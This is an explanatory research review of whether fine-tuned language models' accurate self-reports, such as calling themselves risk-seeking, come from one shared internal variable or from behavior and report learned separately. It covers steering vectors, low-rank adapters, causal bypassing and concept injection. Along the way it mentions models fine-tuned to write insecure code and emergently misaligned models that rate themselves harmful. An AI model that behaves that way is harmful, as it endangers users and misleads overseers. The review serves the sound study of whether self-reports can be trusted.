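# Out-of-context reasoning as an explanation of language models' self-reports: one shared latent variable, or behavior and report learned in parallel?

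## What needs explaining when a fine-tuned model describes itself correctly?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. If that dataset consists of examples of some behavior, the model learns the behavior. Sometimes it can also describe the behavior, although no example in the dataset describes it. Several teams have reproduced this effect since 2025, and researchers still disagree about what inside the model makes it possible.

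The simplest case is a model fine-tuned to choose gambles. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) each describe fine-tuning a model from Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, on choices between two options, A and B. One option was safe, such as a small guaranteed reward, and the other was a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of a larger reward. The right answer was always the gamble, which was sometimes A and sometimes B, and the word "risk" never appeared.

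The experimenters then asked the model about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues used three kinds of question: whether it prefers risk or safety, which way it thinks fine-tuning has pushed its choices between lotteries, and where it stands on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). The second question reveals that the model was fine-tuned, but not in which direction. The model described itself as risk-seeking. In the original version of the experiment, a model asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking", as quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Wang and colleagues also trained models always to take the safe option, and those models described themselves as safe, so the answer is not just a fixed habit the model had before fine-tuning.

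Models can also correctly report fine-tuned behaviors other than gambling. Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write code with security holes, then asked it whether the code it writes is secure. They trained another to play a game in which it steers a conversation to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", but never says the word itself. They then showed it a list of ten words and asked which one it wants the user to say.

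Answers like these are self-reports, meaning a model's answers to questions about its own dispositions or reasons, given with no examples of its behavior in the prompt (the text the model receives). They are not always correct. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which presents a method for training models to report what they have learned, describes the ability as unreliable without such training. But it is strange that self-reports are ever correct, given what fine-tuning rewards.

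### What the training rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The text passes through a stack of layers, each made of many simple processing nodes, and the connections between nodes have adjustable strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training consists of adjusting these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.

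The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. The list of all these numbers is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, takes the next examples, and repeats. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of fine-tuning as choosing weights $\Phi$ that maximize

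$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the desired answer, and $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$. In the gambling data the answer is one letter, so the inner sum shrinks to a single term, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the gamble's letter. If the model gives that letter a probability of 0.5, the term is about −0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.97, the term rises to about −0.03.

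The terms in this sum cover only the letters that follow pairs of options, so the training objective doesn't score how the model describes itself. A model that took every gamble and described itself as timid would get the same score as one that took every gamble and described itself as risk-seeking. Yet the experiments produce models that take gambles and correctly describe themselves as risk-seeking.

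An explanation has to show why fine-tuning changes the model's self-description in the correct direction. Some change is unsurprising, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. An update that makes it choose B in a question about lotteries can also change what it writes about poetry or about itself.

The model also cannot get the answer by looking back at its choices, because the experimenters ask the question in a fresh prompt. If the prompt included twenty of its choices and all were gambles, the model could infer from them that it tends to gamble. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) took the same precaution in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, where they fine-tuned models to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters. They put the choices and the questions about preferences in separate context windows (a context window is all the text available to the model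 at one time).

Their experiment also rules out guessing. A match between a model's reports and its choices is puzzling only if ordinary assumptions would not have produced it anyway. Before any training on these characters, all but the smallest of their models already reported preferences that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both. For example, a model might assume that people like quiet washing machines, then choose and answer accordingly. They therefore randomly chose which preferences to train, so that an accurate report had to reflect something learned in training.

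### Out-of-context reasoning

The gambling model's self-description is one of several results on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information seen only in training, and not in the prompt, to answer a different kind of question. In the earliest such experiment that Wang and colleagues recount, researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot named Pangolin, including the fact that Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training data contained no German conversations and the prompt contained no description of Pangolin, so the model had to act on a statement it had learned in training.

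In the gambling case, the inference goes the other way, from behavior to a statement that appears nowhere in the training data. This is inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring a hidden fact from many training examples, none of which states it. The same thing happens when a model fine-tuned only on distances to an unnamed city identifies the city as Paris, or when a model fine-tuned only on a function's inputs and outputs writes down its formula. The hidden fact is a latent variable, an unstated quantity that explains the training data. It is the city's identity in the distance example and an appetite for risk in the gambling example. The appetite for risk explains all the right answers to the lottery questions, which would otherwise look like a random series of As and Bs.

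"Reasoning" is used loosely here, since the model need not work through an argument when it answers. Much of the inference may already have happened during training, as gradient descent found weights that fit hundreds of examples through one common property. "Latent variable" can mean either the hidden quantity or the model's internal state that encodes it. The dispute over self-reports is about whether one such internal state underlies both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself.

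### What researchers can see and change inside a model

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations, the numbers that the layers compute as they process a text, change from prompt to prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines activations as vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that represent the current context. Each layer receives the vectors from the layer before, adds its own contribution and passes the result on.

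A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and directions in that space often carry meaning. Truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of requests are among the examples in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). This makes a simple kind of experiment possible. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations in order to change its output:

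$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha d,$$

where $h$ is the activation at some layer, $d$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength. The weights stay as they were. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by running a model on the word "Love", running it again on "Hate", and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. The model ordinarily continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

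Researchers can also find a steering vector by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting only the vector until the model gives the desired answers. Wang and colleagues did this with the gambling data. The method matters for self-reports because later layers process what the vector has changed, and, as Lu and colleagues point out, the effect on the output depends on the context. The same vector could therefore make the model answer "B" when shown a pair of lotteries and "risk-seeking" when asked about its character.

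Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, change the model in a more flexible way. Full fine-tuning alters every weight, which is expensive in a model with billions of them. Hu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the layer with its adapter computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

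where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is again a scaling constant. The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank one adjusts 8,192.

A rank-one adapter is close to a steering vector. $A$ is a single row, so $Ax$ is a single number, and $B$ is a single column, so the adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector $B$. The input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter in one layer was enough to make a model report its taste for gambles. Fine-tuning can therefore add very little and still produce the report, so most of what the model needs to produce it must have been there beforehand.

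To compare two such vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, a measure of how far they point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated (perpendicular) ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far more than chance would give, even though it would look like a poor match in two or three dimensions.

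### One cause inside the model, or two

According to the shared-latent account, fine-tuning sets a single internal variable, roughly "how much to favor risk". This variable would cause both the gambles and the self-report, which is why the self-report matches the behavior. As a possible mechanism, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the concept before fine-tuning, that many of its internal circuits already used it, and that fine-tuning pushes the activations toward it.

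According to the parallel-learning account, training changes the behavior and the self-report through separate internal components. The two agree because the same dataset shaped both. After training, either could change without the other.

In both accounts the behavior and the report have a common cause, but the accounts differ on where that cause is. A shared latent variable would be a cause inside the model that acts each time it makes a choice or answers a question about itself, whereas behavior and report learned in parallel would share only their training history. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* favors a stronger reading than either, in which the model knows its tendencies at least partly through introspection, by reading its own internal state while it answers.

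Atkinson and colleagues distinguish a self-report's faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the model does, from its grounding, meaning that it causally depends on the state or process it describes. The gambling experiments establish faithfulness but leave grounding open, since fine-tuning might make a report accurate through a process that doesn't involve the state it describes (a problem known as causal bypassing). *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly treats agreement between questionnaire answers and behavior as a correlation that, at best, suggests a common origin in training.

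The difference matters in practice because questioning a model takes less work than testing its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, describe how practitioners give a model a questionnaire in place of a full behavioral test, assuming that one disposition underlies what it says and does. Recent evidence counts against this as a general assumption. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations and found a correlation of only 0.04 between prediction and behavior. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior just as well, at 0.28. An accurate self-report after fine-tuning is therefore something of an exception, and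 whether anyone should rely on it depends on what produces it.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the gambling model again, this time to be careful. If one variable drives both its choices and its self-description, and the new training works by turning that variable down, the model should start to describe itself as careful without being trained to do so. If separate components produce the choices and the self-description, the training could correct the choices without changing the self-description. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that had become harmful through fine-tuning rated themselves as harmful, and that their ratings moved back after further training repaired the behavior. A shared variable would produce this result, but the further training could also have changed the behavior and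 the ratings separately.

The same problem arises in new situations, without any retraining. A model that has learned to gamble with prize money may be cautious about surgery. The LessWrong post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* warns that training cannot supply a self-description for every context, so a stored one such as "I am risk-seeking" may be wrong wherever the behavior has not carried over. A report that depends on the state behind the choices is more likely to change when they do. It would still be wrong if something else about surgery, such as a habit of deferring to doctors, overrode the model's appetite for risk when it made the choice but not when it described that choice.

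## Can a model infer a hidden fact from indirect data and put it into words?

The gambling experiments leave some doubt about how much the model inferred, because "risk-seeking" is vague and the answer could go in only two directions. Inferring a city or a formula is a harder test, because a model is unlikely to guess the right one by luck. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built five tasks of this kind in *Connecting the Dots*. They mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer OpenAI models have long since replaced, so the success rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The tasks are still useful, and Wang and colleagues used two of them in their own experiments.

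Each task begins with a hidden value $z$, the latent. The experimenters generate the training documents $D$ from $z$ with one function and the test questions $Q$ from $z$ with another:

$$D \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

Suppose $z$ is the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. Then $\varphi_T$ produces statements such as "City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney", and $\varphi_E$ produces questions such as "Which country is City 50337 in?" Inductive out-of-context reasoning is the ability to infer $z$ from the training documents $D$ and use it to answer the questions $Q$. For a fair test, the questions must differ in form from the training documents, the model must need $z$ to answer them well, and the prompt must contain nothing from $D$. The model must also use what it knew before fine-tuning, for example to answer a question about the city's food when the training documents give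 only distances.

Some questions ask for $z$ directly, such as "What function does f compute?" Treutlein and colleagues call these reflection questions. They are the closest thing to a self-report in these experiments, but they are defined as asking only about the hidden quantity, not about any internal state that might encode it.

### Naming a city from its distances

In the Locations task, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each under a random code name. The training data gave distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known city. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance picks between them. The experimenters made this harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounding the result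 to the nearest hundred. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no example revealed the answer by naming a nearby city. As a hint, an instruction at the top of every prompt explained that a GPS company encodes real cities with ID numbers.

The experimenters fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with 5,045 examples for each hidden city. The models' estimates of distances to far-off cities that were not in the training data were off by 283 km on average. When asked to name the hidden city, the models were right 56 percent of the time.

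The models could also pick Paris from a list of large French cities, even though Lyon is only about 400 km away. Fame probably helped, because in other trials the models answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment. But fame can't explain everything, because their models could tell London from Paris, which are about as close together as Ankara and Istanbul.

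The food questions required a further step. A model had to choose which of five dishes people commonly eat in City 50337, and the four wrong dishes could all come from neighboring countries. For Paris, one list included boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and a German butter cake. On questions like this, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The paper describes this as two-hop reasoning, from the code name to the country and from the country to its food. Fine-tuning had taught the models only distances and directions, so they must have learned the link between France and the dish in earlier training.

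The models did worse on distances under 2,000 km, including the zero distance between a hidden city and the same city under its real name. The authors think the models had trouble producing numbers smaller than any they had seen in training. Whatever the cause, a model could identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge the distance between the two.

### Writing down a function

In the Functions task, each training document was a few lines of Python code that applied a function with a meaningless name to a number and printed the result. For example, a function called "kwoats" turned −75 into −19. This fits both dividing by four and rounding down, and adding 56, so the model needed several examples to identify the rule. There were 19 functions, including $x + 14$, $3x + 2$ and the remainder after division by 2. The 96,000 training documents contained about 13 examples for each combination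 of function and input.

The experimenters then asked GPT-3.5 to define each function in Python, ran the code and checked the outputs. The models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that combine multiplication and addition, such as $3x + 2$. They could choose which name belonged to a given definition, and tell whether a function's outputs were whole numbers, fractions or true/false values. They could also find an input that would produce a given output, although every training example went from input to output.

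Models could still define functions such as $x + 883$ when the experiment was repeated with larger constants. The repeat tested whether the earlier result arose because the functions were so common that the model had met each of them many times before.

The models did much worse at combining functions. The researchers found this test too hard for the models without related training examples, so for eight of the functions they included examples that fed one function's output into another or added and subtracted outputs. They then tested the models on functions that had never appeared in such combinations. Accuracy exceeded the baseline by only 6 percent for feeding one function's output into another and by 20 percent for adding and subtracting.

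### Adding up weak evidence

In the Coins task, a model may have to take many documents into account, because each document gave the result of only a single flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails by the same amount. The favored side came up with probability 0.7 in half of the fine-tuning runs and 0.8 in the other half.

To see how much evidence it takes to tell these apart, suppose that an observer sees $n$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand. The observer answers "0.8" if the number of heads passes some threshold. The number of heads is roughly normally distributed, with mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. This standard deviation is $0.458\sqrt{n}$ for the 0.7 coin and $0.4\sqrt{n}$ for the 0.8 coin. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than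 1.28 standard deviations 10 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time with either coin, the observer therefore needs a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the lower mean and 1.28 below the higher one. The means are $0.1n$ apart, so

$$1.2816\,(0.458 + 0.400)\sqrt{n} = 0.1\,n, \qquad n = \left(\frac{1.2816 \times 0.858}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 121.$$

Treutlein and colleagues used exact binomial probabilities and got 122, or 200 flips for 95 percent.

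When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favored 0.8, but models trained on 0.8 coins favored it more strongly. The experimenters could use the strength of this preference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Evidence spread across more than a hundred documents had affected the answers, though not enough to make most of the 0.7 models answer correctly.

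In Parity Learning, the hidden values were eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training document showed only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even, which usually isn't enough to determine any one variable. After training, GPT-3.5 assigned a variable's correct value an average probability of 80 percent. It could also use the values in new code, for example to predict which of two words a program would print.

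### Luck, recall or learning

A model that answers "Paris" for one code name might give the same answer for any code name. To check for this, the authors kept the right answer and shuffled the names for most free-answer questions. A model without the fine-tuning would be too easy to beat, because such models often refuse to name a city when they don't recognize the code name. If the first function is $x + 14$, the authors measured how often the model answers "$x + 14$" when asked about that function, and how often it does so when asked about the others. A model that always gives one of the 19 definitions but ignores the name would be right one time in 19 on average, or about 5 percent. A higher score means that the model has connected each name with its own function.

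This still doesn't show when the model makes the connection. It might memorize the distances during training and work out the city only when someone asks. One test of this possibility gave a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning up to 200 relevant training documents in its prompt and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The model essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned model. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 generally made little difference.

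The authors conclude that the models probably learned the hidden values during fine-tuning. They argue that a model that can't infer a city from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by silently recalling distances from training. This is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because fine-tuning supplied thousands of examples for each hidden city. This difference matters least for the coins, where 200 flips would have been enough for an ideal observer. The argument also depends on the models being bad at in-context learning. In early tests GPT-4 was already better at it than GPT-3.5, so the same experiment on a current model might show a weaker contrast.

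### A hidden fact with no name

In all the tasks so far, the hidden value has a name, such as "City 50337", that appears in both the training documents and the test questions. The model can associate what it learns during training with that name, then recall it when a question uses the name. For self-reports about risk, the lottery data contains no code name for the model's appetite for risk, and a question about the model's character need not mention lotteries.

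Mixture of Functions is the task closest to this situation. For each fine-tuning run, the experimenters chose two of five functions: $x + 5$, $x - 1$, $3x$, half of $x$ rounded down, and the remainder when $x$ is divided by 2. Each training document used one of the two, picked at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. It did not name the function or mention that there were two. If the pair was $x - 1$ and $3x$, a model that saw −9 as its first input had to learn to answer −10 about half the time and −27 the other half. The models learned this almost perfectly. They had acquired a tendency to respond in certain ways to a certain kind of prompt, and a preference for gambles can be described the same way.

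The reflection questions listed all five functions and asked which ones the experimenter could have chosen. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right two, so picking a pair at random would succeed one time in ten. The models did poorly but beat the baseline. They also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest next output could be.

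*Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can report a hidden pattern even when it has no name under which to look the pattern up. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this ability with a model's description of its own trained behavior, but the two may involve different processes inside the model.

Mixture of Functions is the task most like a self-report, but it differs from one in two ways. The reflection questions followed a prompt in the style of the training data, with the outputs blanked out, because the experimenters found that this helped. The models were therefore reminded of the task, as they wouldn't be by a general question about character. The questions were also about the experimenter's choice of functions, not about the model itself. This task had the weakest results. It is also one of the two tasks where in-context learning beat the baseline, so it is harder to rule out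 that the model worked out its answer from recalled examples.

### Newer models

Treutlein and colleagues repeated Parity Learning on Meta's Llama 3 models, which again scored above the baseline. Wang and colleagues later ran Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 and found that success depended on how they fine-tuned the model. With a low-rank adapter on every layer, the model got almost none of the test questions right. With an adapter on a single layer, which worked much like a steering vector, it did well on questions about the function $3x + 2$. Single-layer adapters also had some success for Tokyo, but only in a few middle layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that a single-layer adapter does better because it is less able to overfit, or learn quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to other questions.

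So the effect is not limited to OpenAI's older models, but good performance on the training task doesn't guarantee it. A fine-tuned model may be unable to describe what it has learned because it had enough freedom to fit the data in some other way.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a related case in which a model learned a new word, "~flattery", that changed its answers. When asked to describe the sentiment of the "~flattery" answer it was about to give, the model wrote that the answer would be "as warm and encouraging as possible", and added that the user was clearly brilliant and insightful. The description was accurate but was itself flattering, so it is hard to tell how much the model was reporting the behavior and how much it was just producing it.

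### One stored value or many side effects?

The variety of correct answers is good evidence that the models stored something like the hidden value. The training data on distances didn't include City 50337's real name, country or food. If fine-tuning had changed the answer to each question separately, it would be a strange coincidence if all the new answers fit Paris. If it instead linked the code name to the model's existing representation of Paris, the other answers would follow from what the model had already learned. The same reasoning applies when a model can define a function, invert it and match it to its name.

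Poor performance at combining functions is only weak evidence that a model hasn't stored them. A program with two stored functions could easily feed one into the other, but language models are bad at combining remembered facts in general. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent open models on chains of facts that they demonstrably knew, without letting them write out any reasoning. The models got 37 to 64 percent right on chains with two links. With the facts in the prompt, they got at least 94 percent right on chains of up to three links.

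The differences in accuracy between similar functions are harder to explain. Models defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x + 5$. They often answered $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead, which suggests they had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. The authors suggest possible causes, including how the model splits text into tokens, the influence of the other functions in the training data, and noise.

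A reader of the authors' post about the paper asked whether a model's definitions at least agree with its own predictions. One author found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well each model computed a function on inputs outside the training range and how often it defined the function correctly. The author also examined a model that had learned $1.75x$. Its definitions included $2x$, $2.8x$ and $3.5x$, but its outputs fit the true function much better than they fit these definitions. If the model had computed both its definitions and its outputs from a single stored multiplier, without error, then when it wrote $3.5x$ it should also have multiplied by 3.5.

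This was an informal check, and its detailed part covered one function in one model. The result may also mean only that the model stores the right value but puts it into words unreliably. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found a similar gap without fine-tuning. Models were given a few points from an unknown function in the prompt, and their numerical predictions could follow a clear trend even when they didn't reliably describe that trend in words.

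The coins offer another way to compare behavior with report, because the models learned the wrong probabilities. A model trained on flips with a bias of 0.8 predicted the favored side about 97 percent of the time, and one trained on 0.7 did so about 82 percent of the time. If a report draws on the same variable as the behavior, it should match these exaggerated values rather than the true ones. That might explain why even the 0.7 models leaned toward 0.8 when asked. Rescoring the reports with the learned probabilities as the right answers left the multiple-choice scores unchanged. When the models wrote the probability themselves, rescoring made GPT-3.5's results worse and GPT-4's better, so the test didn't settle whether report and behavior share a variable.

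Comparisons between models also suggest that performing a task well is not enough for a model to report the hidden fact well. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task in Coins, Mixture of Functions or Parity Learning, but on average it did better on the test questions. In the Llama 3 experiment, the smaller model was better at stating the value of a variable, and the larger one was better at using it in some kinds of code.

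A model may report a fact correctly and still fail to use it when answering other questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models directly on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts at least 97 percent of the time, and they could usually give the other facts needed, such as who leads Japan. But they correctly answered only about 30 percent of questions that required combining the two, such as who leads the country that the person is a citizen of. At the point where the model had to use the new country to find its leader, its activations often still resembled those for the old country. When Shi replaced them with activations for the new country, one model's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent.

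The Locations models, by contrast, never practiced saying that City 50337 is Paris and had no earlier belief about it to overcome. Their success on the food questions also suggests that they had more than a word to repeat. The results most likely mean that fine-tuning stores a value that several abilities can use but that the model often states only roughly. Many of the errors are near misses, such as Istanbul for Ankara, $x + 2$ for $x + 5$, and $2x$ for $1.75x$. A rough value might be enough for a self-report about risk, since "risk-seeking" needs only the right direction.

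### Is it reasoning?

Treutlein and colleagues describe what their models do as a "non-transparent form of learning and reasoning". One commenter on their post found the result unsurprising and doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. The commenter's example was the function $x - 176$. A language model can discuss this function before any fine-tuning, so it must already be able to represent it internally. In the commenter's account, the function's code name at first activates many such representations very slightly. Each training step strengthens the link to the one that improves the predictions, until the name reliably activates "$x - 176$". The model can then define the function because it could already write down "$x - 176$" whenever that representation was active. On this view, fine-tuning only links the name to a representation that the model acquired in earlier training, along with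 the ability to put it into words.

This is a fair point about the word. If the commenter is right, the model never considers several cities and rules out all but Paris. The term still suits the result, because a person would need some thought to reach the same conclusion.

The claim that the result is unsurprising goes too far. One author agreed that the mechanism was possible but pointed out that the models learn the training task much more reliably than they learn to describe it. If fine-tuning only had to connect a name to an existing concept, definitions should be about as reliable as predictions. The failures on $x + 5$ and the all-layer adapters on Gemma 3 show that a model can fit the data without being able to describe the rule.

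The commenter also didn't think the code name was essential. In Mixture of Functions, any prompt in the form of a number, or perhaps any prompt at all, might come to activate the right functions. Applied to the gambling model, this idea is close to the mechanism Wang and colleagues suggest, in which fine-tuning pushes the activations toward the concept of risk whatever the prompt.

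## What do the rival explanations claim, and how could they be told apart?

If fine-tuning pushes the gambling model toward the concept of risk on every prompt, that single change could explain both its choices and its self-description. But other internal changes would also make its self-description match its choices.

### Three causal structures

In the shared-latent account, a single variable represents the model's appetite for risk. When its value is high, later layers convert it into the letter of the riskier option if the prompt presents two lotteries, or into the words "risk-seeking" if the prompt asks about the model's character.

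In the parallel-learning account, one component makes the gamble's letter more likely and another makes "risk-seeking" more likely.

A third possibility is run-time introspection, in which the report depends on the process that produces the choices. When asked about its character, the model might internally run part of the computation it uses to choose between lotteries and describe the result. Anything that changed how the model chooses would then also change the report, even if the change were unrelated to appetite for risk.

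This account can look much like the shared-latent account, because an appetite for risk is an internal state that the model uses while answering. The two accounts predict different reports when something else also affects the choices. For example, a model might take gambles partly because it favors whichever option mentions the larger sum. That tendency would show up in a report based on the choosing process, but not in one based only on the appetite for risk.

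According to the paper that reported the original gambling experiment, the match between the model's words and choices might come from a direct causal link, with the model introspecting as it answers, or from a common cause, with both being effects of the same training data. A common cause could mean either a shared latent variable or parallel learning, so comparing words with choices in more models, or for more behaviors, can't separate those two accounts. To separate them, an experimenter has to change something inside the model, follow both outputs during training, or retrain one output and see whether the other changes.

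### A toy model of partial sharing

The accounts sound like a choice between one component and two, but a real network could lie somewhere in between. A made-up model with two internal features illustrates this. It isn't an estimate of anything in a real network. Let $s$ be a surface cue, such as a pull toward the option with the larger sum, and let $t$ be a trait, the appetite for risk. The tendency to gamble, $B$, reads both features. The tendency to describe oneself as risk-seeking, $R$, reads only the trait:

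$$B = 0.8s + 0.6t, \qquad R = t.$$

Both features start at zero. Training rewards gambling and ignores the self-description, so gradient descent moves the features in the direction that raises $B$ fastest, which is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If it moves them a distance of 2 in that direction, it adds 1.6 to the surface cue and 1.2 to the trait. The effects are

$$\Delta B = 0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.6 \times 1.2 = 2.0, \qquad \Delta R = 1.2.$$

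The self-description has moved in the correct direction, although it was never scored during training. An experimenter can now delete what training added to one feature and measure what remains. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a report computed at run time from $B$ itself.

| | After training | Trait change deleted | Surface-cue change deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to gamble | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
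| Report that reads the trait | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Report that reads the choosing process | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.72 |

Deleting the trait change removes the whole effect on the trait-reading report but only 36 percent of the effect on behavior. The remaining value of 1.28 still favors the gamble, so an experimenter who only counted which option the model picks might see no change in behavior. They could then wrongly conclude that behavior and report have separate causes, even though both depend on the trait.

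How much the behavior and the report share depends on the cosine similarity $c$ between the directions that control them, which is 0.6 in this model. If both directions have length 1, training that raises the behavior by some amount raises the report by $c$ times that amount, and deleting the change along the report's direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the behavioral effect. A single variable controls both if $c$ is 1. If $c$ were 0.3, deletion would leave 91 percent of the behavioral effect, yet training would still have moved the report the right way, which is all that a correct answer of "risk-seeking" requires.

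The explanation fails when the cosine is zero. Suppose the report depends only on a third feature, $v$, which has no influence on the choices. Then changing $v$ has no effect on $B$, so the gradient entry for $v$ is zero and training never changes it. The same holds outside the toy model, because gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the score on the training examples. (Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly, but that gives no information about risk.) Lottery questions therefore provide no training signal to a component that affects only self-descriptions, and defenders of the parallel account have to explain where that signal comes from.

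The component may have influenced the choices, either weakly or only early in training before other components took over, which would be partial sharing with a small overlap. Alternatively, the two computations may use some of the same weights, even though no single activation drives both answers.

Shared weights alone don't explain why the self-description changes in the correct direction. Most likely, the model's original training included a lot of text in which people who take gambles also call themselves risk-takers, which linked the two in the weights. An advocate of parallel learning who accepts this concedes part of the rival account, because the agreement between behavior and self-description then depends on a connection that existed before fine-tuning. The accounts still differ on whether one variable drives both outputs in the fine-tuned model.

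### Causal bypassing

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, a researcher would normally change the state and check whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett, in the LessWrong post that named causal bypassing, point out that the intervention might also change the report by a path that bypasses the state. The report would then be accurate after every intervention without depending on the state.

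Fine-tuning is especially prone to this problem because it changes many things at once. It might make a model risk-seeking and separately store the fact that the model is risk-seeking. Atkinson and colleagues call a model that reports accurately through an ungrounded mechanism a "correct confabulator". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the researchers who first trained models on random preferences allowed for this possibility. Using random preferences rules out common sense as the source of a model's accurate reports, but it doesn't rule out stored self-knowledge.

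Parallel learning is a case of causal bypassing. A shared variable is harder to classify, because whether a report is grounded depends on what it is taken to describe. In the toy model, the report "I have an appetite for risk" is grounded as a description of the trait, because it depends on the trait. As an explanation of why the model picks gambles, the same report leaves out the surface cue, which accounts for most of the effect. Atkinson and colleagues count a shared proximal cause, one close to both the report and the behavior in the chain of computation, as evidence of grounding. They look for one with attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to an answer.

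As a remedy, Morris and Plunkett propose finding an intervention that changes an internal state and could plausibly produce a correct report only through that state. They knew of only one experiment that met this standard.

### Reporting an injected concept

In that experiment, called concept injection, researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the vector for a word is the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, minus the average for other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the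 best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

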